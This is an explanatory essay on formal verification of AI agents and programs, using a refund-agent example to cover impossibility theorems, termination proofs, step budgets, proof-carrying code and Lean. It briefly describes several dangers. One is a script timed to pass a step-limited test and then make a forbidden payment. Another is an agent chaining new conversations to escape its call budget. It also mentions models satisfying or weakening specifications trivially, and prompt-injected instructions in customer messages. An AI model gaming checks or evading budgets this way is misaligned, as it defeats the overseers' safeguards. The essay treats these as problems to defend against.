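They prove that no system can be all three. Let A be a system that judges whether programs always stop. As in the proof about the halting problem, a program G runs A on G's own text, loops forever if A outputs that G stops, and otherwise stops at once. If A answered that G stops, G would loop forever and the answer would be false. A safe A therefore never gives that answer, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this proof, but A can never output that G stops. This simple version assumes that A always finishes. In the full version, G receives a purported record of a run of A and checks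 it, so the proof also covers systems that run forever or make random choices.

The human does better than A here because the human may assume that A is safe. A second AI system that makes the same assumption could just as easily prove that G stops, but would fail on a program written against it. Panigrahy and Sharan raise a similar point about improved versions of A, and they don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general.

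The impossibility result still holds under a looser definition of safety. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that only have to be roughly calibrated, meaning that when the system outputs "halts" with some probability, the program's real probability of halting must be within 0.25 of it. For every such system that always finishes, some program provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99, yet the system abstains on it.

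"Safe" in this theorem refers to what a system claims, so a system can be unsafe in this sense without harming anyone. The refund agent could answer "don't know" about G forever and still obey rules 1 and 2. The definition of AGI is also strict, since a system that solves every other problem doesn't count as AGI if it fails on G. The theorem matters to someone who wants an AI verifier to settle everything that people can settle, but it doesn't affect a limit on payments.

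### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and *tractable*, meaning that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system. The first argument is computational and relies on known results that sound and complete verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks and undecidable for Turing-complete systems. The second argument, which is statistical, is that a verifier with limited time can try only finitely many inputs, and two systems may agree on all of those and differ elsewhere.

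Agarwal illustrates the statistical argument with a system that has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. The system outputs 1 for inputs above θ and 0 for all others, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, which means it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs. A verifier that tries the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the output 1 every time from both a system with θ = 0.04, which is aligned, and one with θ = 0.06, which is not. To stay sound, it must reject both, including the aligned one.

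But a verifier could read θ directly. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system, and here the system is one number. Comparing that number with 0.05 takes a single step and always gives the right answer, so this verifier is sound, complete and tractable. The proof works only because it replaces the verifier Agarwal defined with one that can only submit inputs.

Even a verifier of that limited kind can certify every aligned system in the example except the one with θ equal to 0.05. It can do this by trying the input 0.05, because the output is then 1 exactly when θ is below 0.05. Agarwal proves that a verifier with n queries must wrongly reject all aligned systems in an interval at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, but in that proof an opponent places the boundary between aligned and misaligned *after* the verifier has chosen its inputs.

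The trilemma doesn't depend on the statistical argument. The computational argument alone shows that no verifier for ReLU networks can be sound, complete and tractable, on the usual assumption that P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, a verifier that can read the weights could check linear specifications of ReLU networks in polynomial time. The statistical barrier would therefore not remain for such a verifier, although Agarwal maintains that it would.

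The statistical argument applies to anyone who cannot see inside the system. A shop that uses a rented language model over the internet can only send messages and read the replies, so it can't prove a claim about all possible messages unless it can try every one. The company that trained the model has the weights, so it is not limited to trying messages.

Agarwal also reports an experiment on a small ReLU network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square of inputs. The verifier used interval bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's value for every input in the region. It certified smaller squares covering up to 49% of the area and returned "inconclusive" for those covering 64% or more.

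Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the statistical barrier, but the verifier analyzed the network's weights without running it on any inputs, and each certificate covers infinitely many inputs. Where the verifier failed, either its computed ranges were too imprecise, which becomes more likely as the region grows, or the network really does output less than 0.5 somewhere. The second is plausible because the network reached only 95% accuracy in training. A complete verifier could have determined which explanation was correct.

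### Choosing a system that can be proved

The main reply to all these theorems is that designers need a proof only for the system they choose to build, not for arbitrary software. They can plan the system around the proof, leave out whatever would hinder it, and abandon a design if the proof fails, so they don't have to build HaltHarm or the program that searches for its own certificate.

This reply also makes incompleteness much less of a problem, because the engineer needs only one design that passes, even though a sound verifier fails to verify infinitely many good ones.

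To defeat the reply, a theorem would have to show that no system capable of the task can be proved safe. None of these papers shows that. Alfonseca and colleagues come closest when they write that problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change rule out the restrictions that verification needs, but they offer this as a judgement, without a proof.

The reply assumes, however, that somebody designs the part that needs the proof. Engineers choose a language model's architecture and training procedure, but the weights come from an automatic search for numbers that produce good outputs on examples. Nothing in that search favors weights for which a short proof exists. Anyone who wants to prove something about the weights must look for structure in billions of numbers after training, and start again when further training changes them. Developers can instead make the proof part of the search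 and keep training until a verifier accepts the result. That requires a specification in terms of the network's inputs and outputs, which is easy to write for "at least 0.5 on this square" but not for "gives the customer a correct answer".

Designers can still choose what to build around the network, such as the payment loop, so the shop doesn't have to prove anything about the weights for rules 1 and 2. They also choose which language the scripts use and how long they may run, and they can reject any script that isn't in a class they know how to check. Melo and colleagues similarly use architectures built so that they always halt.

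### Random programs and hostile ones

All these theorems describe the worst case. To study ordinary cases, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe, meaning that they would eventually perform a forbidden operation. He then tested the programs by running each for a fixed number of steps and passing those that had not performed a forbidden operation by then.

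With eight steps, the test caught every unsafe program of 4 instructions but passed 30.2% of the unsafe programs of 24 instructions. With 64 steps it missed two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and with 128 or more it missed none. Pérez-Acle left out programs whose behaviour he could not establish. Unsafe random programs usually perform the forbidden operation early, and at every length at least half had done so by step 6.

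Sound verification did well on simple programs too. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small version of the language, and his sound methods certified 98.2% of them as safe, with no false certificates.

Longer tests did not help with confidentiality. At 64 steps or more, the test still rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. At 4,096 steps it wrongly rejected 5,434 programs, all of which published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds. Wherever the test stops, one output is longer than the other, and the test counts this as a leak.

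These percentages hold for programs with randomly chosen instructions. A language model doesn't write its scripts that way, so they may not apply to the refund agent. They give no information about programs written to get past the test. In Pérez-Acle's template for such programs, the program counts down from a number d and performs the forbidden operation at step 2d + 3. With d = 63, it does so at step 129, just after a 128-step test has passed it. If the shop lengthens the test to 4,096 steps, the attacker can change d to 2,047. A customer who can paste a script into a message can do this without knowing any computability theory.

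## Guaranteeing that the system stops

We can guarantee that a program stops either by proving that it will or by running it under a limit that forces it to.

### Ranking functions

Suppose a script adds up the refund for a list of returned items:

```
while items:
    total = total + price(items.pop())
```

A loop that removes one item on each pass must end, because the number of items left is a whole number that falls with every pass and can't go below zero. A quantity like this is a *ranking function*. It gives every state of the program a value that falls with every pass, and no sequence of these values can fall forever. Turing proposed the method in 1949, thirteen years after he proved that the general halting problem is undecidable.

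A single whole number isn't always enough. Suppose the script works through a queue of orders and learns how many items an order contains only when it opens that order. The number of items left can then jump from 1 to 5,000. We can instead use the pair (orders left, items left in the current order) and compare pairs in dictionary order, using the second number only when the first numbers are equal. Opening an order lowers the first number, and handling an item lowers the second while the first stays the same. Such pairs can't keep decreasing forever either. No single whole number would work, because its starting value would limit the number of passes in advance, and the next order may contain any number of items.

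A proof that a program terminates may give no useful information about how long it will run. Termination provers can prove that Ackermann's function, a standard test case, terminates. Its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits, and the usual program reaches that value by adding one at a time.

### What automatic provers achieve

A ranking function is usually easy to check but hard to find. *Termination Proofs for Systems Code* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2006) describes a tool called Terminator that builds a list of measures instead of looking for one function for the whole program. It starts with an empty list and searches for a path around a loop on which no measure in the list falls. When it finds one, it looks for a measure that does fall along that path, adds it to the list and searches again. If no such path remains, the program terminates. If Terminator can't find a falling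 measure for some path, it reports a possible bug.

In one example, a loop runs while x < y and y < z, with y above zero. Each pass either adds y to x or sets z to x − y. Terminator first finds the path that keeps adding y to x, and records that x rises while it stays below y. Then it finds the path that changes z, and records that z falls while it stays above y. With both measures recorded, it finds no further path, and the proof is complete.

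The check has to cover any number of passes through the loop, not just one. Suppose a loop has two counters, a and b, and odd passes lower a by one and raise b by one, while even passes do the reverse. One counter falls on every pass, but the loop never ends because both counters return to their starting values after two passes. Terminator therefore compares all pairs of moments at which the program reaches the same point in the loop.

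Cook and colleagues ran the tool on 23 Windows device drivers of up to 35,000 lines to check whether the drivers' routines always return control to the operating system. It found eight bugs that Windows developers confirmed and raised 65 false alarms, most of them about loops over linked lists. For seven drivers, it proved that every routine returns control. The slowest driver took 44 hours to analyze.

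Hurd's *Proof Pearl* formalises Terminator's analysis in higher-order logic and proves that if the analysis succeeds, the program terminates. Termination provers can still produce faulty proofs. Frohn (2026) lists one from AProVE among this year's Termination Competition results. AProVE also took third place for termination at SV-COMP (2026), the annual competition for software verifiers.

Language models can also judge whether programs terminate. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,328 C programs from SV-COMP 2025. A wrong "terminates" lost 32 points, a wrong "runs forever" lost 16, and "unknown" scored zero. Each model answered ten times per program, and the result counted as "unknown" if its definite answers disagreed. GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, behind only PROTON, the winning verifier.

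The rules required no evidence that a program terminates, but they did require evidence that a program runs forever: an infinite path that a separate tool could check. Only about 41% of GPT-5's and Claude's correct answers that a program runs forever came with a valid path. A model's answer about a script is therefore no guarantee, but the shop could have the model suggest a ranking function and use a sound checker to confirm that it decreases on every pass. A bad suggestion would fail the check and waste only some of the shop's time.

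### Adding a counter, or restricting the language

We can also add a ranking function to a program that lacks one. The interpreter sets a counter to 10,000, lowers it by one with each instruction and stops the script at zero. The same short proof then shows that every script stops, including the one that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. But the shop loses the result of any script that needs more than 10,000 instructions to finish.

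Another option is a language in which every program ends, such as one whose only loop is "repeat this n times", with n fixed before the loop starts. Every such language leaves out some computations that end, though this hardly matters for a simple task like adding up prices. If the language's programs are numbered, one computation it leaves out is f(n), defined as the result of program n on the input n, plus one. Computing f always finishes because program n always finishes. But no program in the language computes f, because program n's result on the input n differs from f(n).

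### The eBPF verifier

Linux enforces such limits in its kernel, the core of the operating system. Users can load small programs called eBPF programs into the kernel, where an endless loop could freeze the whole computer. The kernel has accepted these programs since version 3.18, released in December 2014. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes how a verifier checks each program when it is loaded.

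Until Linux 5.3, the eBPF verifier rejected every program with a loop. It now accepts loops but follows them one iteration at a time. According to eBPF Docs, a loop of 100 iterations, each with 20 instructions and a few branches, counts as a few thousand instructions. As it does so, the verifier tracks the range of values that each register and stack slot can hold (Linux kernel documentation, *eBPF verifier*).

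The eBPF verifier processes at most a million instructions. Alden (2025), in *Taking BPF programs beyond one-million instructions*, explains that the verifier can't solve the halting problem, so it has to treat a program as running too long unless it can prove otherwise. Its designers gave up completeness to get soundness, although researchers have found flaws in the verifier, which a later section covers. Most programs stay far below the limit, but *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) reports that Cilium, a large project built on eBPF, regularly has to adjust its code so that the verifier accepts it.

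Programmers can avoid some of this with a function called `bpf_loop()`. They pass it the body of the loop and the number of repetitions, and the kernel runs the loop itself. LWN, a Linux news site, points out that the verifier can then confirm immediately that the loop will end.

### Ethereum's gas

Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared ledger, runs programs from strangers and doesn't check beforehand whether they stop. Each instruction uses some *gas*. Whoever sends a transaction sets a maximum amount and pays for what the transaction uses. A program with an endless loop runs out of gas after finitely many instructions. If a transaction runs out, the network undoes all its changes to the ledger and keeps the fee.

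Gas metering allows good programs that a verifier would reject, but it doesn't show in advance whether a program will finish its work. Rolling back a transaction that runs out of gas matters as much as counting the gas, because it prevents the transaction from leaving its changes half made.

### A budget for the refund agent

The shop can limit each conversation to 200 calls to the language model, with at most 4,096 tokens per reply:

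```
calls = 200
while calls > 0 and not done:
    calls = calls - 1
    reply = model(messages, max_tokens=4096)
    messages, done = act(reply)
```

The function `act` does what the reply asks for, such as running a script. The ranking function is `calls`, the number of calls remaining. A conversation can generate at most

200 × 4,096 = 819,200 tokens.

This figure counts only the tokens the model generates. If each call also includes 100,000 tokens of earlier conversation, the model processes up to 20 million input tokens in total, and a budget in euros has to cover them.

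The proof assumes that `act` always returns and that nothing else can change `calls`. The first assumption is more likely to fail. For example, Terminator found a bug in a Windows driver that reads data from another driver in a loop. If the other driver reports success but delivers zero bytes, the loop repeats forever. A refund script could get stuck in the same way if the bank's server keeps returning "try again". A limit on steps would end that loop, but it wouldn't help if the server never responds, because a script takes no steps while it waits. To handle that case, the shop needs a time limit enforced by a separate process.

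A script may also start another program that keeps running after the script finishes. If the agent can write to the shop's own inbox, it could even open a new conversation with 200 fresh calls, which could open another, so the chain might never end even though each conversation does. The budget therefore has to cover everything that a conversation starts. On Ethereum, when one program calls another, the gas that the second program uses comes out of the first program's supply.

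Stopping a program partway can make it break rules it would otherwise obey. The payment loop in the first section calls `refund(order, amount)` and then lowers `left`. Suppose the shop keeps `left` on disk, and a time limit stops the loop just after it pays 400 euros but before it lowers `left`. When the loop restarts, `left` is still 1,000, so the day's refunds can reach 1,400 euros. The invariant was correct, but its proof assumed that each pass runs to the end.

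Lowering `left` before paying protects rule 1, but a stop between the two steps leaves a customer without a refund and the day's limit 400 euros too low. To avoid this, the shop can store each payment under its own number before making it, and after a restart ask the bank whether that payment went through.

A conversation can stop without satisfying rule 3. When the loop runs out of calls, it should at least send the customer a fixed message saying that a person will take over.

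### Halting as a route to alignment

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that an AI system's alignment becomes decidable once the system is certain to halt. They propose building systems from components that always halt, such as the layers of a neural network, and combining them only in ways that preserve this property. They assume a *judge*, a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. If the judge rejects the model's output, the system returns a stock output that the judge accepts, so the system satisfies the judge on every input. For agents, which run the model in a loop, they suggest a global step counter or a built-in parameter that forces the model into a final state.

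Even if a system halts on every input, its behavior may be undecidable. One script in the first section ran a computation M for n steps when customer n wrote in, and hung if M had stopped by then. A version that overpays instead of hanging always halts, but no algorithm can decide for every M whether it ever overpays. Melo and colleagues avoid the problem in their neural network example by fixing the input at L bits, which leaves 2^L inputs to check. Stopping an agent after a fixed number of steps T also leaves a finite number of cases to check, because a program can read only a limited amount of input in T steps.

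Safety depends mostly on the judge. A model that produces no output can't cause a payment, so it needs to halt only to give the customer a result.

The guarantee then depends on having a judge. The judge for rule 2 is a single comparison. The judge for rule 1 also needs the record of the day's payments, because refunds that are each acceptable can together exceed the limit. Nobody knows how to write a judge for "the customer gets a correct answer". Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty, and write that "this decidability is not a solution for the alignment problem".

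The paper also suggests giving the system a reason to stop. Its utility would be R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. This guarantees halting only if the system maximises that utility, and the paper sets out to determine whether a trained model pursues the objective its designers specified. A counter outside the model can stop the system whether or not the model pursues that objective.

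### The reply from Trakhtenbrot's theorem

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) objects that finite, halting machines don't solve the problem. The objection uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list exactly the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a grid that records what each memory cell contains at each moment.

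The proof again uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run, in which M begins in its starting state, each moment follows from the one before by M's rules, and M reaches a halting state. This sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when M halts, so its negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever. An algorithm that listed all the sentences true in every finite structure would therefore confirm that M runs forever for every M that does, which no algorithm can do.

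Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations, but concedes that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed structure is safe. The shop has one agent, with a known amount of memory and a known step limit, so the theorem doesn't affect it. A particular program may still have a proof that holds for all memory sizes. The proof about the payment loop is one, because it doesn't depend on how much memory the computer has. The theorem also doesn't affect the judge of Melo and colleagues, because the judge examines one output at a time, regardless of what the model would do in other configurations.

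The objection is stronger for a system that rewrites itself, because the rewritten system may be one that nobody has checked. A later section covers such systems.

Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking even one fixed structure is PSPACE-hard in the worst case when specifications are written in a logic with unrestricted recursion. No polynomial-time method can therefore check all such specifications, on the usual assumption that P ≠ PSPACE. The paper claims that the result also rules out every sub-exponential method, but this does not follow. Rule 2 still requires only a comparison of two numbers.

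### What a limit of T steps costs the checker

If only the first T steps of a program count, we can decide whether it makes a forbidden payment by running it for T steps, as in the first section. Pérez-Acle proves that his other two rules are also decidable under this limit. For confidentiality, we run the program once with each value of the secret bit and compare the outputs. For "every request gets an answer", we run it on each of a fixed number of requests.

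He also proves that no checker can be much faster on every program. Suppose D always finishes and correctly determines whether a program makes a forbidden payment within T steps. We can then write a program that contains D and the number T:

```
d():
    if D(d, T) outputs "permitted": make the forbidden payment
    otherwise: do nothing
```

If D answered early enough for d to act within its T steps, the answer would be wrong. D must therefore spend about T steps on d, apart from the overhead of running one program inside another. The length of d grows only with the number of digits in T, so d stays short. Raising the limit from a thousand steps to a billion adds six digits to d and makes D's worst-case running time about a million times longer. Pérez-Acle wrote programs like d against several checkers, and only the checker that used all T steps was right for every T he tried.

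In the worst case, therefore, a code check that is always correct can't be much faster than running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions have no outside effect. The eBPF verifier avoids this limit because it is allowed to reject harmless programs.

The theorem also shows how much computation may be needed to use the argument that real computers are finite. A program with m bits of memory must stop or repeat a state within 2^m steps, so we can set T = 2^m, and the theorem then gives a worst case on the order of 2^m steps. At a billion steps per second, that is about 18 minutes for 40 bits (about 10^12 steps) and 38 million years for 80 bits, so Melo and colleagues' view that 2^80 is tractable seems optimistic.

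This lower bound has a gap because Pérez-Acle doesn't show that the difficult program can run in only m bits of memory. Its text is about m bits long, but it runs the checker inside itself and may need more memory for that. For programs that do fit in m bits, he proves the weaker result that an always-correct checker needs roughly m bits of memory, minus an amount that depends on the length of the checker's code.

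At 10,000 steps per script, the shop can run every script in full. It runs each one once in a sandbox, where `refund` only adds the requested payment to a list, and then passes the list to the payment loop. It shouldn't run the script again for real after checking the list, because the script might read different data the second time.

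## Guaranteeing that what the system produces is correct

A script that stops may still return the wrong amount. Nobody can prove in advance that a language model will write only correct scripts, but the shop doesn't need such a proof if each script comes with a proof that it is correct.

### Finding a proof and checking one

A simple program can check a formal proof line by line. The proof has finitely many lines, so the check ends, and the outcome doesn't depend on who wrote the proof.

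We can search for a proof by generating all possible texts in order of length and checking each one. This search eventually finds a proof of any provable statement, but it never ends if the statement has no proof. For any sound system of axioms strong enough to describe computations, no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof.

In *generate-and-check*, an untrusted system searches for an answer together with a certificate, and a sound checker accepts or rejects the pair. A language model that guesses badly, or follows instructions hidden in a customer's message, can't make the checker accept a false claim. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's weights, and the model can try as often as the budget permits.

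In return, the shop has to reject some correct scripts. A few have no certificate, like the program that searches for a certificate of its own safety. Many more have a certificate that the model fails to find.

### Dividing an amount by repeated subtraction

Suppose a customer bought a bundle of n items for a cents and returns one of them. The agent writes a script that works out an equal share for each item:

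```
q = 0
r = a
while r >= n:
    r = r - n
    q = q + 1
```

At the end, q is the share and r is what remains. For 1,000 cents and three items, q is 333 and r is 1. The specification, for whole numbers a and n that are not negative, is

a = q·n + r and 0 ≤ r < n.

As with the payment loop, the proof needs an invariant. Here it is a = q·n + r together with r ≥ 0.

1. Before the first pass, q is 0 and r is a, so q·n + r = 0·n + a = a.
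2. Suppose the invariant holds and the loop makes another pass, which means that r ≥ n. The pass lowers r by n and raises q by one. The new values give (q + 1)·n + (r − n) = q·n + r = a, and r − n is not negative because r was at least n.
3. The loop ends only when r < n. Together with the invariant, this is the specification.

This establishes partial correctness. Hoare used the same program as his worked example in 1969, with a formal proof of twelve lines.

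Now suppose n is 0, perhaps because a faulty record lists a bundle with no items. The proof still holds, because none of its three steps assumed that n is positive. But the loop never ends, because subtracting zero leaves r unchanged and r ≥ 0 remains true. The proof also implies this, since if the loop ended, r would satisfy 0 ≤ r < 0, which is impossible.

Hoare pointed out that his rules provide no basis for proving that a program stops. He thought it was probably better to prove only that the result is correct if the program stops, and let the computer give a warning when it has to abandon a program. Toccata's *Euclidean division*, a machine-checkable version of his example, requires a positive divisor n and uses the remainder r as the ranking function. If n is at least 1, r falls on every pass and can't go below zero, so the script always stops and is totally correct. Something has to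 ensure that n is at least 1, and the script can do this itself by testing for n = 0 at the start and reporting an error.

### Proof-carrying code

In 1997, Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, described how a computer can safely run a program from a stranger. A digital signature would show only who supplied the program, and even trusted people make mistakes. Necula requires the supplier to attach a proof that the program obeys the rules of whoever runs it. For the refund agent, the method would work as follows:

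1. The shop publishes a safety policy. It lists the operations that a script may use, the condition that each operation requires, what is true when the script starts and what must be true when it returns.
2. The agent writes a script and supplies an invariant for each loop.
3. A small program turns the script, the invariants and the policy into a logical formula, the *verification condition*. If the formula is provable, the script obeys the policy. For the division script, the formula combines the three steps of the proof above.
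4. The agent searches for a proof of the formula by any method it likes, and sends the proof along with the script.
5. The shop computes the formula again from the script it has received and checks that the proof proves exactly this formula.
6. The shop runs the script as often as it wants, with no further checks against the policy.

Because the shop computes the formula itself, the agent can't substitute an easier one. If someone tampers with the script or the proof in transit, the check usually fails. If it still passes, the altered script also obeys the policy. A false invariant does no harm either, because it makes the formula unprovable.

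The checker can be very simple. Necula encoded proofs so that checking one amounts to checking types, as a compiler does, and a plain implementation takes a couple of pages of code. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) applied the method to packet filters, small programs that select which network packets the operating system passes to an application. Each filter's proof took one to three milliseconds to check and needed checking only once, after which the filter ran without safety checks. According to Necula, the filters were ten times faster than equivalent ones in BPF, the interpreted forerunner of eBPF.

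Necula proved that a certified program reads only memory that the policy permits and that, if it terminates, its final state meets the specification. This is partial correctness, so a script also needs a ranking function or a step limit to ensure that it stops.

The difficult part was producing the proofs, especially finding loop invariants. The supplier can make this easier by changing the program, for example by adding a test for a condition that is hard to prove. Necula still doubted that the approach would scale to programs of realistic size, and hoped that compilers would one day generate the proofs. Language models now do some of the work of producing proofs.

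### The kernel of a proof assistant

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013, is both a programming language and a *proof assistant*, a tool for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean relies on a correspondence between logic and programming in which a proposition is a type and a proof is a program of that type (*As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, The Indian Express).

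A user of Lean writes down a statement. The user or an AI system then writes the proof, usually with the help of *tactics*, programs that search for parts of it. Tactics can be long and complicated, but they must produce a complete proof object. A comparatively small program called the *kernel* checks whether that object has the type that corresponds to the statement. As long as the kernel is correct, a faulty tactic therefore leads to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem. The kernel sometimes needs a long computation to compare two expressions, so users can set a time limit and treat a timeout as a rejection.

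Human referees can't always verify a proof. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, ran to hundreds of pages and included extensive computer calculations. Referees spent years on it and could not certify all of it, so Hales turned to machine checking.

Lean and Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, normally also require evidence that a program terminates, which helps with the shop's scripts. Dafny would reject the division loop until the agent either added a precondition that n is at least 1 or handled n = 0 separately.

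### How often AI systems succeed

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models can write a program and its proof from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications and tested nine models on those that passed their quality checks, except for one large Lean collection with weaker specifications. For most tasks, each model had five attempts. It saw the verifier's error messages between attempts but had no human help.

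| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The last column is useful because the shop has a verifier, so it can run all nine models and keep any script that passes. With ordinary code, nobody would know which of the nine answers to use.

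Dafny and Verus pass most of the logical work to an automatic solver, while Lean needs a more explicit proof. Bursuc and colleagues also suggest that the models had seen Lean mainly in mathematics rather than software. The models wrote programs easily in all three languages but struggled with the proofs. Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines, about the size of a refund script.

Completing existing proofs is easier. Each of the 782 tasks in DafnyBench supplies the program, and the model adds the missing invariants and hints. The best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model in 2025, and to about 96% for all models combined. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes this as rapid progress on local repairs and uses the broader benchmark for harder tests.

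Larger programs remain difficult in 2026. *Vero* (2026) contains 43 tasks based on real software repositories, each with several modules, in which an agent must write both the code and the proofs in Lean. The best agent fully solved 27 of them. Ten were not solved by any tested agent, even in a second mode of the benchmark. The tasks include no concurrent programs that exchange messages, although agents with several tools often work this way.

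In mathematics, Axiom Prover ranked first on Lean's public leaderboard of hard formalisation problems, with 264 solved. Most of these problems already have a known informal solution. Outside participants submit the proofs, and the ranking counts problems solved, so it doesn't measure how much people helped.

### OpenAI's mathematics releases

In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results on open problems, with proofs in Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the proofs contained no use of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the mathematical arguments came from the model and that staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs.

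The October 6 release was much larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. The model spent the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation on an average result, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems.

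OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that none of the three had a Lean proof. A kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, some to repair a proof and others to correct a claim or clarify its assumptions, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

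Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the majority that still lack a Lean proof. Results with a Lean proof also need checking, but a reader can concentrate on what the Lean code states and assumes.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

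The division script meets its specification, but the specification may not be what the shop wants. If the three items in a 100-euro bundle normally cost 80, 10 and 10 euros, a customer who returns a 10-euro item receives 33.33 euros. Rule 2 doesn't prevent this, because the refund is below the order's price. The proof is correct, but it shows that the script refunds equal shares, and the shop wanted to refund the price of the returned item.

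The conventions of a formal language can also cause mistakes. In Lean, dividing a whole number by zero gives zero, and subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers also gives zero. A theorem about "a divided by n" therefore covers n = 0, where it may state something its author did not intend.

Bursuc and colleagues measured how common such mismatches are by inspecting five randomly chosen successes for each language and source of tasks. In about 15% of them, the specification was a poor translation of the original, and in another 9% it was too weak. Nearly a quarter of the sampled successes were therefore valid proofs about a different task from the intended one. An earlier check, in which a language model compared each translation with its source, had missed these faults. The rate among all specifications may be lower, since weak specifications are easier to satisfy and so turn up more often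 among successes.

OpenAI's October release has the same problem. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code (about 13%), the code never states the paper's main theorem, according to a Xena Project passage quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI published the code as an accompaniment to the papers and did not claim that it covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

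Sometimes it takes a specialist to notice that a formal proof establishes less than claimed. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which the company called part of a famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical post on the physicist Peter Woit's blog, objects that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence, and that the official problem description explicitly excludes this form unless it is accompanied by further results.

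Even when the formal theorem is right, its proof may not support the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's September result on the equations of fluid motion doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it can replace a faulty step with a different argument that works. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code reflects a real solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Readers can rely on the Lean version to know whether the theorem is true, but they still have to check the written argument if they want to build on it.

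Likewise, if the refund agent sends the customer an amount and an explanation of how it reached that amount, the certificate covers only the amount.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem. Their theorem places resolving ambiguities in mathematical text arbitrarily high in a hierarchy of undecidable problems. Like the other impossibility theorems, this one concerns a method that must work for every text, so a mathematician can still compare one short statement with its translation.

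Someone who understands the purpose therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses, but not the proof. For the shop, this means writing a few specifications for common kinds of script and reusing them. The agent should never choose the specification for its own script, because it could pick whichever is easiest to satisfy. A tool called Comparator can then check that the theorem in the agent's file matches the one the shop wrote. Lean's leaderboard uses it to check submissions automatically.

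### Specifications that anything satisfies

If we delete r < n from the division specification, only a = q·n + r and r ≥ 0 remain. A script that sets q to 0 and r to a then meets the specification without dividing anything. In Bursuc and colleagues' sample, the models gave trivial solutions like this when the specification was weak, and these solutions were correct for the task as written.

Models can also weaken the specification, for example by changing the required result to `true`, which every program satisfies. The benchmark's validation script stops models from altering the specification.

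We can look for a weakness in the specification by testing whether it accepts results that we know to be wrong. For a = 1,000 and n = 3, the full specification rejects q = 0 and r = 1,000, while the shortened one accepts them. Such tests can reveal a weak specification but not rule one out.

Sometimes we can do better and prove that only one result fits. Suppose that (q, r) and (q′, r′) both meet the full specification for some n of at least 1. Then

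(q − q′)·n = r′ − r.

Both remainders lie between 0 and n − 1, so the right-hand side is smaller than n in absolute value. The left-hand side is a multiple of n, so both sides must be zero and the two results are the same. The shop then knows that no trivial script can pass, but it still has to decide whether it wants equal shares. The method doesn't work for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as suggesting a replacement product.

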